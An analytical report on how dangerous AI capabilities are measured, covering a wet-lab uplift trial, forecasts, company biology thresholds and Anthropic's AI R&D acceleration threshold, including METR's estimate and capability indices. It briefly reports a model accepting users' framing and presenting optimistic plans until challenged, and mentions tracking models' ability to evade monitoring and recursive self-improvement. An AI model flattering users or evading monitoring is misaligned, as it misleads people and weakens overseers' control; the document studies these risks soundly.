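The secondary outcomes lean towards a small benefit from AI. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks and finished growing cells about six days sooner. The table's one significant difference is weaker evidence than it appears, because it was one of many comparisons and excludes people who dropped out, possibly for reasons related to their group. Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results overlap, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier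 ones.

After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and concluded that an effect larger than 2.6-fold was unlikely. This is probably the trial's most useful number for policy. But it depends on an analysis chosen after the trial and applies to mid-2025 models used by beginners in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped.

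### What forecasters expected from the trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports these median forecasts for the share of beginners who would complete all three core tasks.

| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
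|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 generalists with strong track records | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, although they knew the work best. They may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner, but 17 people are too few to be sure that virologists in general forecast worse.

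Experts in the institute's earlier study underestimated how soon a model would match top virologists on a written test, but this time forecasters overestimated how much models would help in a laboratory. A forecaster who responded to the first mistake by expecting faster progress everywhere would have done even worse on the second question.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's result. Their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would raise their estimate only two- or threefold, which makes sense if laboratory skill is one of several obstacles.

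They expected 7% of an AI group to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A repeat of the same size would be too small to confirm a rise from 5% to 7%.

### How high scores and no significant uplift can both be true

Before a model can help, a beginner in a laboratory has to notice the problem, pick out the relevant details and describe them in technical language, all of which an expert has already done in a written test. Most VCT questions in the version described above come with an image, but 40% of the AI group in the trial never uploaded one. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

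The models also made mistakes that beginners couldn't catch. On the DNA task, they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

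A made-up example shows how these obstacles reduce the effect of a good test score. Suppose a beginner can solve half of all laboratory problems using the web. For the other half, the beginner asks a model a usable question 40% of the time, and the model answers 44% of those questions correctly, about o3's score on the VCT. The share of problems solved rises from 50% to 59%:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.59

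If a task involves three such problems, the chance of finishing it rises from 12.5% to about 20%. That is a real benefit, but a trial with about 76 people in each group would usually fail to detect it.

If beginners instead asked usable questions 80% of the time and the model answered 90% of them correctly, they would solve 86% of problems and finish the task 64% of the time. Much of that gain would come from asking better questions, which a test of the model alone does not measure. Uplift could therefore rise quickly if people learn to use models better, or if models get better at asking beginners for missing details.

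Skilled users may already benefit more than less skilled ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise a bad answer and ask a better follow-up question, and they warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Cai reports that AI-written protocols worked when researchers tested them in laboratories. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and other tools can automate some of the laboratory work.

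### Precaution at the lower threshold

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a lower threshold for known weapons and a higher one for new weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it gives meaningful help to people with basic technical training who want to create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. Anthropic calls its lower threshold CB-1 and its higher one CB-2, where CB stands for "chemical and biological".

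Both companies applied stricter safeguards before they had shown that a model had reached the lower level. Anthropic said in its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 that it could not rule out that the model had reached the level then in force, so it released the model with the corresponding protections. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, but it kept the precautions.

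Waiting for proof of danger would make little sense when missing a real danger is much worse than adding unnecessary safeguards. If it is 100 times as bad, a company should add safeguards as soon as the probability of danger exceeds 1%.

Anthropic's evidence on Opus 4 included a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with the model scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, and Anthropic had set the level of serious concern at five times. Epoch AI noticed that the group without the model had scored 25%, so reaching that level would have required a score of 125%, which was impossible unless the scale went above 100%.

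More than a year later, Anthropic still finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold. It restricts its strongest models as if they do. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial could use Claude Opus 4 and showed no significant uplift. This doesn't prove the precaution wrong, because the trial could have missed a sizeable benefit and CB-1 also covers planning and other steps outside the laboratory.

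A forecaster can therefore check a prediction of when Anthropic would start treating models as CB-1, but not a prediction of when a model actually crossed the threshold, because nobody knows whether that has happened yet, or when.

### Three judgements on the higher threshold

CB-2 concerns models that could replace the world-leading specialist a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop new weapons. The shortage of these specialists is now the main barrier to developing such weapons.

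Anthropic introduced this wording in 2026. The earlier version focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic called the change a clarification. The new definition is more specific, but it may also be harder to meet. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which sounds close to the older wording. Someone who had used that wording to forecast when a model would cross the threshold could reasonably dispute the outcome.

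The evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 in September was mixed. On a task designing genetic sequences from unpublished data, the model matched the best of 57 people from the top of the American job market in that field. In a planning exercise on protecting crops, five biologists each worked with an expert in language models. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

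Anthropic gave more weight to the model's weaknesses. The model rarely produced new ideas, accepted whatever framing the user gave it, and presented optimistic plans until someone challenged them. Experienced users caught its mistakes, while less experienced users built on them, much as Hong and colleagues had suggested. Biology experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which meant that it saved an expert meaningful time. None gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist.

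Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again judged that it had not crossed CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from another planning exercise. In its biology scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. If 16 hours is two working days, people worked about 7.5 times as fast with the model, up from about four times with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was still poor at judging what was new or important.

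Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic has not said which results would have changed it. He also expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' present weaknesses, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

His worry is reasonable. Anthropic says better prompts and tools already reduce the weaknesses somewhat, though the gaps in knowledge and ideas remain, and a better scaffold might reduce them further. A series of modest improvements also doesn't show how large the next one will be.

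Anthropic has restricted access to some advanced biology abilities since Mythos 5. As with cyber attacks, it did so without waiting to declare a threshold crossed. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in biomedical research must apply for Mythos.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that companies now make many decisions in this grey area, and proposes formal warning levels below the main thresholds. These levels would serve a similar purpose to Google DeepMind's safety buffers, but would depend on which bottlenecks a model has removed rather than on how far its scores are from a threshold.

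### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

A test can rule out a danger if any dangerous model would almost certainly pass it, because a model that fails is then probably safe. To provide strong evidence that a model is dangerous, a test must be so hard that a harmless model would almost never pass. The table shows two hypothetical tests of a model that has a 20% chance of being dangerous before testing.

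| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a dangerous model passes | 99% | 50% |
| Chance that a harmless model passes | 90% | 2% |
| Probability of danger after a pass | 22% | 86% |
| Probability of danger after a fail | 2% | 11% |

A developer needs both an easy test and a hard one. Failing the easy test is strong evidence that a model lacks the dangerous capability, and passing the hard test is strong evidence that the model has it. Passing the easy test or failing the hard one provides almost no evidence either way.

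A low score on the VCT was good evidence that an early model could not give expert help. Anthropic's recent models all score far above the expert average, so the VCT now resembles the easy test and can no longer rule out CB-1. Mythos 5.1 also scored 81% and 87% on two longer virology tasks, above Anthropic's mark of 80%. Anthropic plans to retire a third automated test because it doubts that a good score means the model's designs would work in reality.

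*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model is probably below CB-2 but finds the evidence limited. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the evaluations that mattered most. Only three assessed chemical weapons. Two of them rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and the third rated it zero. The reviewers also estimate that people had 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model on the sequence-design task, so the model's score may be too low. They want new automated tests aimed at the main bottlenecks, more experts, and independent checks of evidence that Anthropic has not published.

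The most convincing of the harder tests would be to make a dangerous weapon. Because that would be unacceptable, evaluators have to use harmless substitutes, and someone then has to judge whether success with a substitute would mean success with a real weapon. Automated tests are faster than trials with people, but they leave out the user, who accounted for much of the difficulty in Hong and colleagues' trial.

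Trials with people can include that difficulty but need many more participants. A trial would need about 340 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 5% to 10%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The 2025 trial, the largest of its kind, was less than a quarter of that size. Researchers could use fewer participants if they chose tasks that about half of beginners can complete, or scored intermediate steps. Either change would give a more precise estimate of uplift, but on something easier than the full sequence, so researchers would still have to judge how much of that uplift would apply to the hardest steps.

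## Anthropic's AI R&D threshold, defined by the rate of progress

Most dangerous-capability thresholds describe something a model could do or help a person do. Anthropic's threshold for AI research and development (AI R&D) also covers a change in speed. The company can reach it if its models start improving twice as fast as before, plausibly because AI is automating the research. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better systems, which then speed up the work further. Determining whether the rate of progress has doubled requires measuring progress on a single scale, so the scale is in effect part of this threshold's definition, while benchmark scores are only evidence for other thresholds.

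### What counts as double

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which must meet two conditions.

- Speed. Anthropic observes or expects "aggregate capabilities" to improve at double the rate it would expect, and double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models, in the absence of significant AI contributions to the research.

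- Cause. Automated research or engineering could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

Doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as was previously made in two. Anthropic illustrates this with effective compute. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each used to grow threefold a year, effective compute grew ninefold a year. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) a year.

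The July revision made clear that AI could double the rate of progress compared with a world without it and still not cross the threshold. For example, if AI progress would have slowed by half because ideas were running out, and AI tools brought it back to the old pace, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, since the trend might simply continue. Anthropic had already revised the definition in April, and it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

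The policy doesn't name an index or a set of benchmarks for aggregate capabilities, and the choice of scale could determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Once a model does, Anthropic must get a full outside review of any risk report on that model that omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. If Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it has promised to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

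### Joining tests that few models share

In practice, the main public measure of Anthropic's progress is its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI based the ECI on a method by Ho and colleagues, which applies item response theory to whole benchmarks. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models tested on only some of them.

Suppose model A took only an old exam and scored 50%, and model C took only a new exam and also scored 50%. Model B took both, scoring 88% on the old exam and 12% on the new one. If both exams have a slope of 0.1 per index point, a score of 50% puts a model at an exam's difficulty, 88% puts it 20 points above, and 12% puts it 20 points below. B is therefore 20 points above A, and C is 20 points above B, so the method places C 40 points above A. Without B, the method could not estimate this gap, because A and C took different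 exams.

In practice the slopes are unknown too, so a program must estimate them together with the abilities and difficulties. This takes many overlapping results, so Ho and colleagues dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score near either end hardly narrows the estimate of a model's ability.

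Slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index. When a model improves from 140 to 150, its expected score rises by 20 percentage points on WeirdML (from 39% to 59%) and by 47 on ARC-AGI (from 25% to 72%). Someone who followed only ARC-AGI might report a breakthrough, while someone who followed only WeirdML might see the same improvement as ordinary progress.

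Like the original scale of Ho and colleagues, the ECI has an arbitrary zero and unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so GPT-5's 15% higher score doesn't mean it is 15% more capable.

A ratio of two growth rates does not depend on these conventions. If a company's progress rose from 10 points a year to 20, and Epoch AI then divided every index value by ten, the rates would be 1 and 2, still a doubling. This makes a relative threshold more sensible than one set at an index value of, say, 170. But a relative threshold also assumes that a point at the top of the scale represents as much ability as a point lower down. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear and says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

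Anthropic's version, the AECI, adds the company's private benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, a set of online notes about the organisation, the AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the public and internal data, so AECI values aren't directly comparable with public ones.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

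In late 2026, METR published the first detailed outside measurement of this kind, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where it interviewed researchers about fifteen times and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), gives these figures for progress since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025.

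| Basis | Progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The interval in the first row understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The second row shows the results when METR changes other choices, such as its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. METR found that most of those alternatives fit the data about equally well. At 1.1 times the earlier rate, progress has barely accelerated, but at 2.9 times, Anthropic is far past its threshold.

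METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025. If the true earlier rate was 20% higher than measured, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

The starting date of the comparison matters even more. Ho and colleagues found a break in the progress of leading models in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their scale, or 1.95 times as fast. METR's baseline begins around that date and so includes the faster rate. This is appropriate because the policy compares new progress with the fastest earlier period. Anthropic's recent progress would look nearly four times as fast if it were compared with progress in the years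 before 2024.

That earlier episode also shows why the policy needs a condition about what causes progress to speed up. The rate of progress almost doubled while AI was doing little AI research. Ho and colleagues attribute the unexpectedly fast progress after September 2024 to reasoning models, which human researchers had developed.

Ho and colleagues' method also raises false alarms. In simulations where progress never sped up, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. If a forecaster thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the rate of progress has doubled, and the method catches 90% of real doublings, an alarm raises that probability only to 44%. METR used a different analysis and much more evidence than a single curve, so the 38% doesn't apply to its result. But a bend in an index is weak evidence without knowledge of what was happening inside the company.

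### How much of the speed-up is AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but is substantially uncertain about this. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Models still couldn't independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

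Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, agreed that the redactions make the work harder to verify, according to Brinsa. Readers can compare the 1.9 figure with the published chart, but they have nothing public to compare with the 80% figure, which the cause condition depends on.

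Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version, worked out what a doubling would require of the researchers. Anthropic's own example illustrates the steps.

1. Effective compute would have to grow 81-fold a year instead of ninefold. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms have to supply a factor of 27 instead of 3. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithms have to improve three times as fast, not twice. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

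2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and only the work speeds up, progress rises with the square root of the work. Algorithms that improve three times as fast therefore need about nine times as much work.

3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the pace. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is ten times.

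In informal polls, Anthropic staff said internal models made them about 12 times faster. The match is striking but not very strong evidence. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the second step depends heavily on how much experiments matter. If researchers' work accounts for 70% of the contribution instead of half, a threefold speed-up in algorithms needs less than five times as much work.

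### A lasting change or a single jump

Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, scored far above Anthropic's earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, suggests it may have been temporary. Leaked information described Mythos as a new tier of models, larger than the Opus ones, so Anthropic may have used more computing power than its trend would predict. If so, later models might return to a slower pace. The analysis also raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own index.

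The pseudonymous commentator dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. If the slope changes ten weeks after the jump, to give researchers time to start using the new model, the new slope is 1.69 times the old one.

A year of data can hardly separate the two accounts. Suppose the index used to rise by 15 points a year. It might now rise by 30 points a year, or it might jump by 6 points at once and then rise by 24 a year, which is 1.6 times the old rate. In both cases, the index would be 30 points higher after a year.

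| Time since the change | Gain at double the old rate | Gain with a jump and 1.6 times the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 15 points | 18 points |
| 12 months | 30 points | 30 points |
| 24 months | 60 points | 54 points |
| 36 months | 90 points | 78 points |

After 12 months, both companies have made the same gain, equal to two years of ordinary progress, so both would meet Anthropic's definition of double the rate for that year. Only one of them will keep up that speed, and the difference becomes clear a year or two later. It could take longer because each model's score has several points of error.

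Data from additional models can help distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting change sooner than waiting for more time to pass. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone are compatible with a one-time jump at Mythos, but that the unreleased models in METR's chart are not. Including the additional models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR also thought that the unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible. Forecasters outside the company would not have had the data on these models, which are the strongest evidence against a one-time jump.

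These two readings are closer than they appear. dprkay concludes that METR is probably right about a rate of around 2 today, but that the rate was about 1.5 for much of 2026. Even a 1.6-fold change of slope would be a large acceleration, though it wouldn't meet a threshold of 2.

### Crossed already, or about to be

Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026 said that AI had greatly sped up the company's research, but by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the company had plausibly exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated from the document's figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models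 were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

By November, Anthropic was telling investors in its share sale filing, which Cotra quotes, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

The evidence on the speed condition alone is close to even. If the upper part of METR's interval follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is at least 2. Anthropic's wording makes the threshold easier to meet, because it requires only an expected doubling and a plausible link to automation. On that reading, Cotra's conclusion is reasonable.

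A stricter reading gives a different answer, because the policy also compares progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, progress without it would be 1.18 times the old rate, and 1.9 is only 1.6 times that. With the same 80% share, total progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate to be double the rate without AI. The policy doesn't specify how to do this calculation, so a forecast of when the threshold will be crossed could be right or wrong depending on the method.

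Extending the index in a straight line predicts that the threshold will never be reached, because the rate of progress on a straight line doesn't change. To forecast that the threshold will be reached, a forecaster has to predict that the line will steepen, and can confirm this only after several more models have appeared.

### Google's steady index

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

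Google DeepMind and Anthropic may both be right. Anthropic may have automated more of its research, or its earlier progress may have been slower and easier to double. Each company also chooses the benchmarks in its own index, so the same models could show a bend on one index and a straight line on the other. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers lies between the two companies' results.

Despite the steady index, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published in late November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). AI can contribute a lot without raising the overall rate of progress if other sources of progress are slowing. Under Anthropic's July revision, such a contribution would not cross the threshold.

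### Measuring progress by prediction error

Instead of using benchmarks, a company could measure pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss trend in November 2026. He proposed that developers agree on shared limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

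Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what models learn in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which they practise tasks such as writing code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary in Japanese, gives the other two: developers can change the measured loss through how they set up training or format the test, and a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

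| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are more than 15 index points apart. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss but is 12 points below o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet are at 130, 133 and 140 despite nearly equal losses. A limit on loss alone would have missed most of the progress from GPT-4o to o3.

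Loss values from different companies aren't comparable either, because each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes can be compared. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others. This plan is sensible for deciding when to slow down, but it doesn't specify which measure should decide whether progress has doubled, and the table shows that the answer could depend on the measure used.

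### If the steps are not equal

The scale may be the weakest point in all these comparisons. Lewis argues that existing measures can usually rank models correctly but can't show how far apart they are.

Suppose a company's models score 100, 110, 120 and 140 on the index at yearly intervals. The index rises by 10 points, then 10, then 20, so the rate of progress has doubled. If the last score were 130 instead, the models would be in the same order, but the index would rise by 10 points every year, with no acceleration. If only the order of the models is known, both sets of scores are equally valid.

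The last value can be changed from 140 to 130 and still fit the benchmark scores if the curve that converts capability into scores, which Lewis calls the link function, changes too. With the standard S-curve, the four models would score 12%, 27%, 50% and 88% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 120 and a slope of 0.1, and a model at 130 would score only 73%. With a curve that is steeper in its upper half, a model at 130 would score 88%, and the four results would fit just as well. Lewis points out that the link function therefore determines the distances between models.

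A second benchmark makes the change harder to defend. Suppose its difficulty is 140 and its slope is also 0.1, so the models score 2%, 5%, 12% and 50%. To place the last model at 130, this benchmark's curve would have to be unusually steep between 12% and 50%, while the first benchmark's curve would have to be unusually steep between 50% and 88%. If all benchmark curves must have the same shape, differing only in how they are shifted and stretched, one altered shape probably can't fit both sets of scores, and 140 is the better value for the last model.

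Lewis accepts that, under this assumption, the mathematics can separate real acceleration from changes in the benchmarks, but doubts the assumption. There is no strong reason why a rise from 22% to 37% should represent the same gain in ability as a rise from 88% to 95% on every benchmark. Real benchmarks also follow the S-curve with varying accuracy. This problem matters in practice, since METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 in alternative analyses that made different assumptions about task difficulty.

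### Agreement between different measures

Faster progress is less likely to be a quirk of one scale if very different measures show it at the same time, such as an index built from exam scores and a time horizon based on how long tasks take humans. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, even though their method doesn't use human task times. Epoch AI's earlier tests found acceleration on three of four measures.

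This agreement is weaker than it sounds. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different subjects, but these figures compare only the order of the models. Two benchmarks can rank models in the same order and still show very different gaps between their scores. The same practices also affect all the measures. Designers write new tasks that current models can almost do, and developers train on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. Lewis therefore thinks that the acceleration of 2024, which appeared in both the ECI and time horizons, may have come from how people build benchmarks.

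Time horizons also support a smaller acceleration than the AECI does. METR's first paper found a doubling time of 207 days for the whole period since 2019, but 143 days for models from 2024. The recent figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, so progress is 1.9 times as fast as the long-run average but only 1.3 times as fast as in the quickest earlier period, which is the one Anthropic's policy uses. The recent figure comes from different tasks and from public models, so it doesn't directly measure Anthropic's progress. The 1.3 ratio is close to METR's 1.4 for all developers.

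Anthropic could also define a step by the effective compute it requires instead of by a curve, as its 81-fold example does. To estimate algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues needed to know how much capability rises with compute, and they measured this rate in three families of Llama models, each family trained with one recipe. Leading models gained about 0.55 units a year on their capability scale, which corresponds to a 16-fold increase in effective compute at one family's rate and nearly 100-fold at another's. If the rate stays constant as models improve, it cancels out of the ratio between old and new progress, but if it changes, progress could double in capability units and not in effective compute, or the reverse.

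One test, which would need no units, is to measure how long another developer takes to match Anthropic's models. Suppose the two started level, the other developer kept improving at the old pace, and Anthropic made two years of progress every year. The other developer would need one year to reach Anthropic's six-month level and two years to reach its one-year level, so the delay would grow by six months every year. Evaluators would only need to rank the models correctly to see when one company's matched the other's. Google's steady index makes Google a possible comparison, provided that both companies ran their models, including unreleased ones, on the same tests. If Google also sped up, the delay would grow more slowly, and the test would understate Anthropic's acceleration.

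## Benchmark tasks compared with research work inside AI companies

Google's threshold for AI research is a model that can do all the work of one of its AI teams. Models would reach Anthropic's threshold if they could replace the company's entire research staff. Benchmark trends can help predict when models will reach these thresholds only if success on benchmark tasks carries over to researchers' work. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published data on how often agents succeed at tasks given to them by the companies' own staff, which can be compared directly with benchmark results.

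### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's November figures cover research tasks that agents finished without human intervention, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company measured success in earlier months, and the November figures probably come from a similar method. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI sorts the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would take, without timing anyone, and leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain.

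Leaving out uncertain outcomes could greatly distort the measured success rate. Suppose the classifier labels the outcomes of 40 out of 100 tasks as uncertain and 46% of the other 60, or about 28, as successes. The true success rate for all 100 could be from about 28% to 68%. The uncertain cases probably include many tasks with no clear right answer, such as choosing between research directions. OpenAI's internal data may therefore favour tasks that are easy to check, as benchmarks do, though probably less strongly.

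Agents also finish many tasks with help. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks. If that proportion held in March, when 13% of these tasks succeeded without help, more than 26% succeeded with or without it. The unassisted rate should be compared with a benchmark, because METR's agents get no help. But an agent that needs one correction may still save a researcher most of a day.

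The Rundown AI notes that researchers delegated a different mix of tasks in October than in March, so better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise. The effect could be large because success rates vary widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If a team's delegated work shifted from 10% checks and 90% inference coding to 40% checks and 60% inference coding, its overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

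Between January and August, OpenAI's staff used agents more for monitoring runs. But they also delegated longer and higher-level tasks, which would hide some of the agents' improvement, so it is unclear whether the trend in the table is too steep or too shallow. OpenAI could find out by giving October's agents a sample of the tasks from March.

### From success rates to a time horizon

METR's success curve can turn the two October figures into a rough time horizon.

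1. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the first group is 2.8 hours and the middle of the second is 5.7 hours, one doubling apart.

2. Success rates of 46% and 35% have log odds of −0.16 and −0.62, so the log odds fall by 0.46 per doubling.

3. The log odds reach 0, or 50% success, about 0.35 doublings below 2.8 hours, at 2 hours 13 minutes.

4. They reach 1.39, or 80% success, about 3.4 doublings below 2.8 hours, at 16 minutes.

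The same steps for March give the other column.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon is much more reliable than the 80% horizon, which comes from extending a curve fitted to tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% or 37% instead of 35%, the 50% horizon would still be between 2.1 and 2.3 hours. But the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes with a success rate of 33% and 10 minutes with a success rate of 37%.

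In September, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On the October curve, agents would complete only 17% of three-day tasks without help. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's claim, because its definition allows for human direction. At the pace in the table, agents would reach 50% on three-day tasks without help around March 2028, which is also OpenAI's target date for a full automated AI researcher.

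### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

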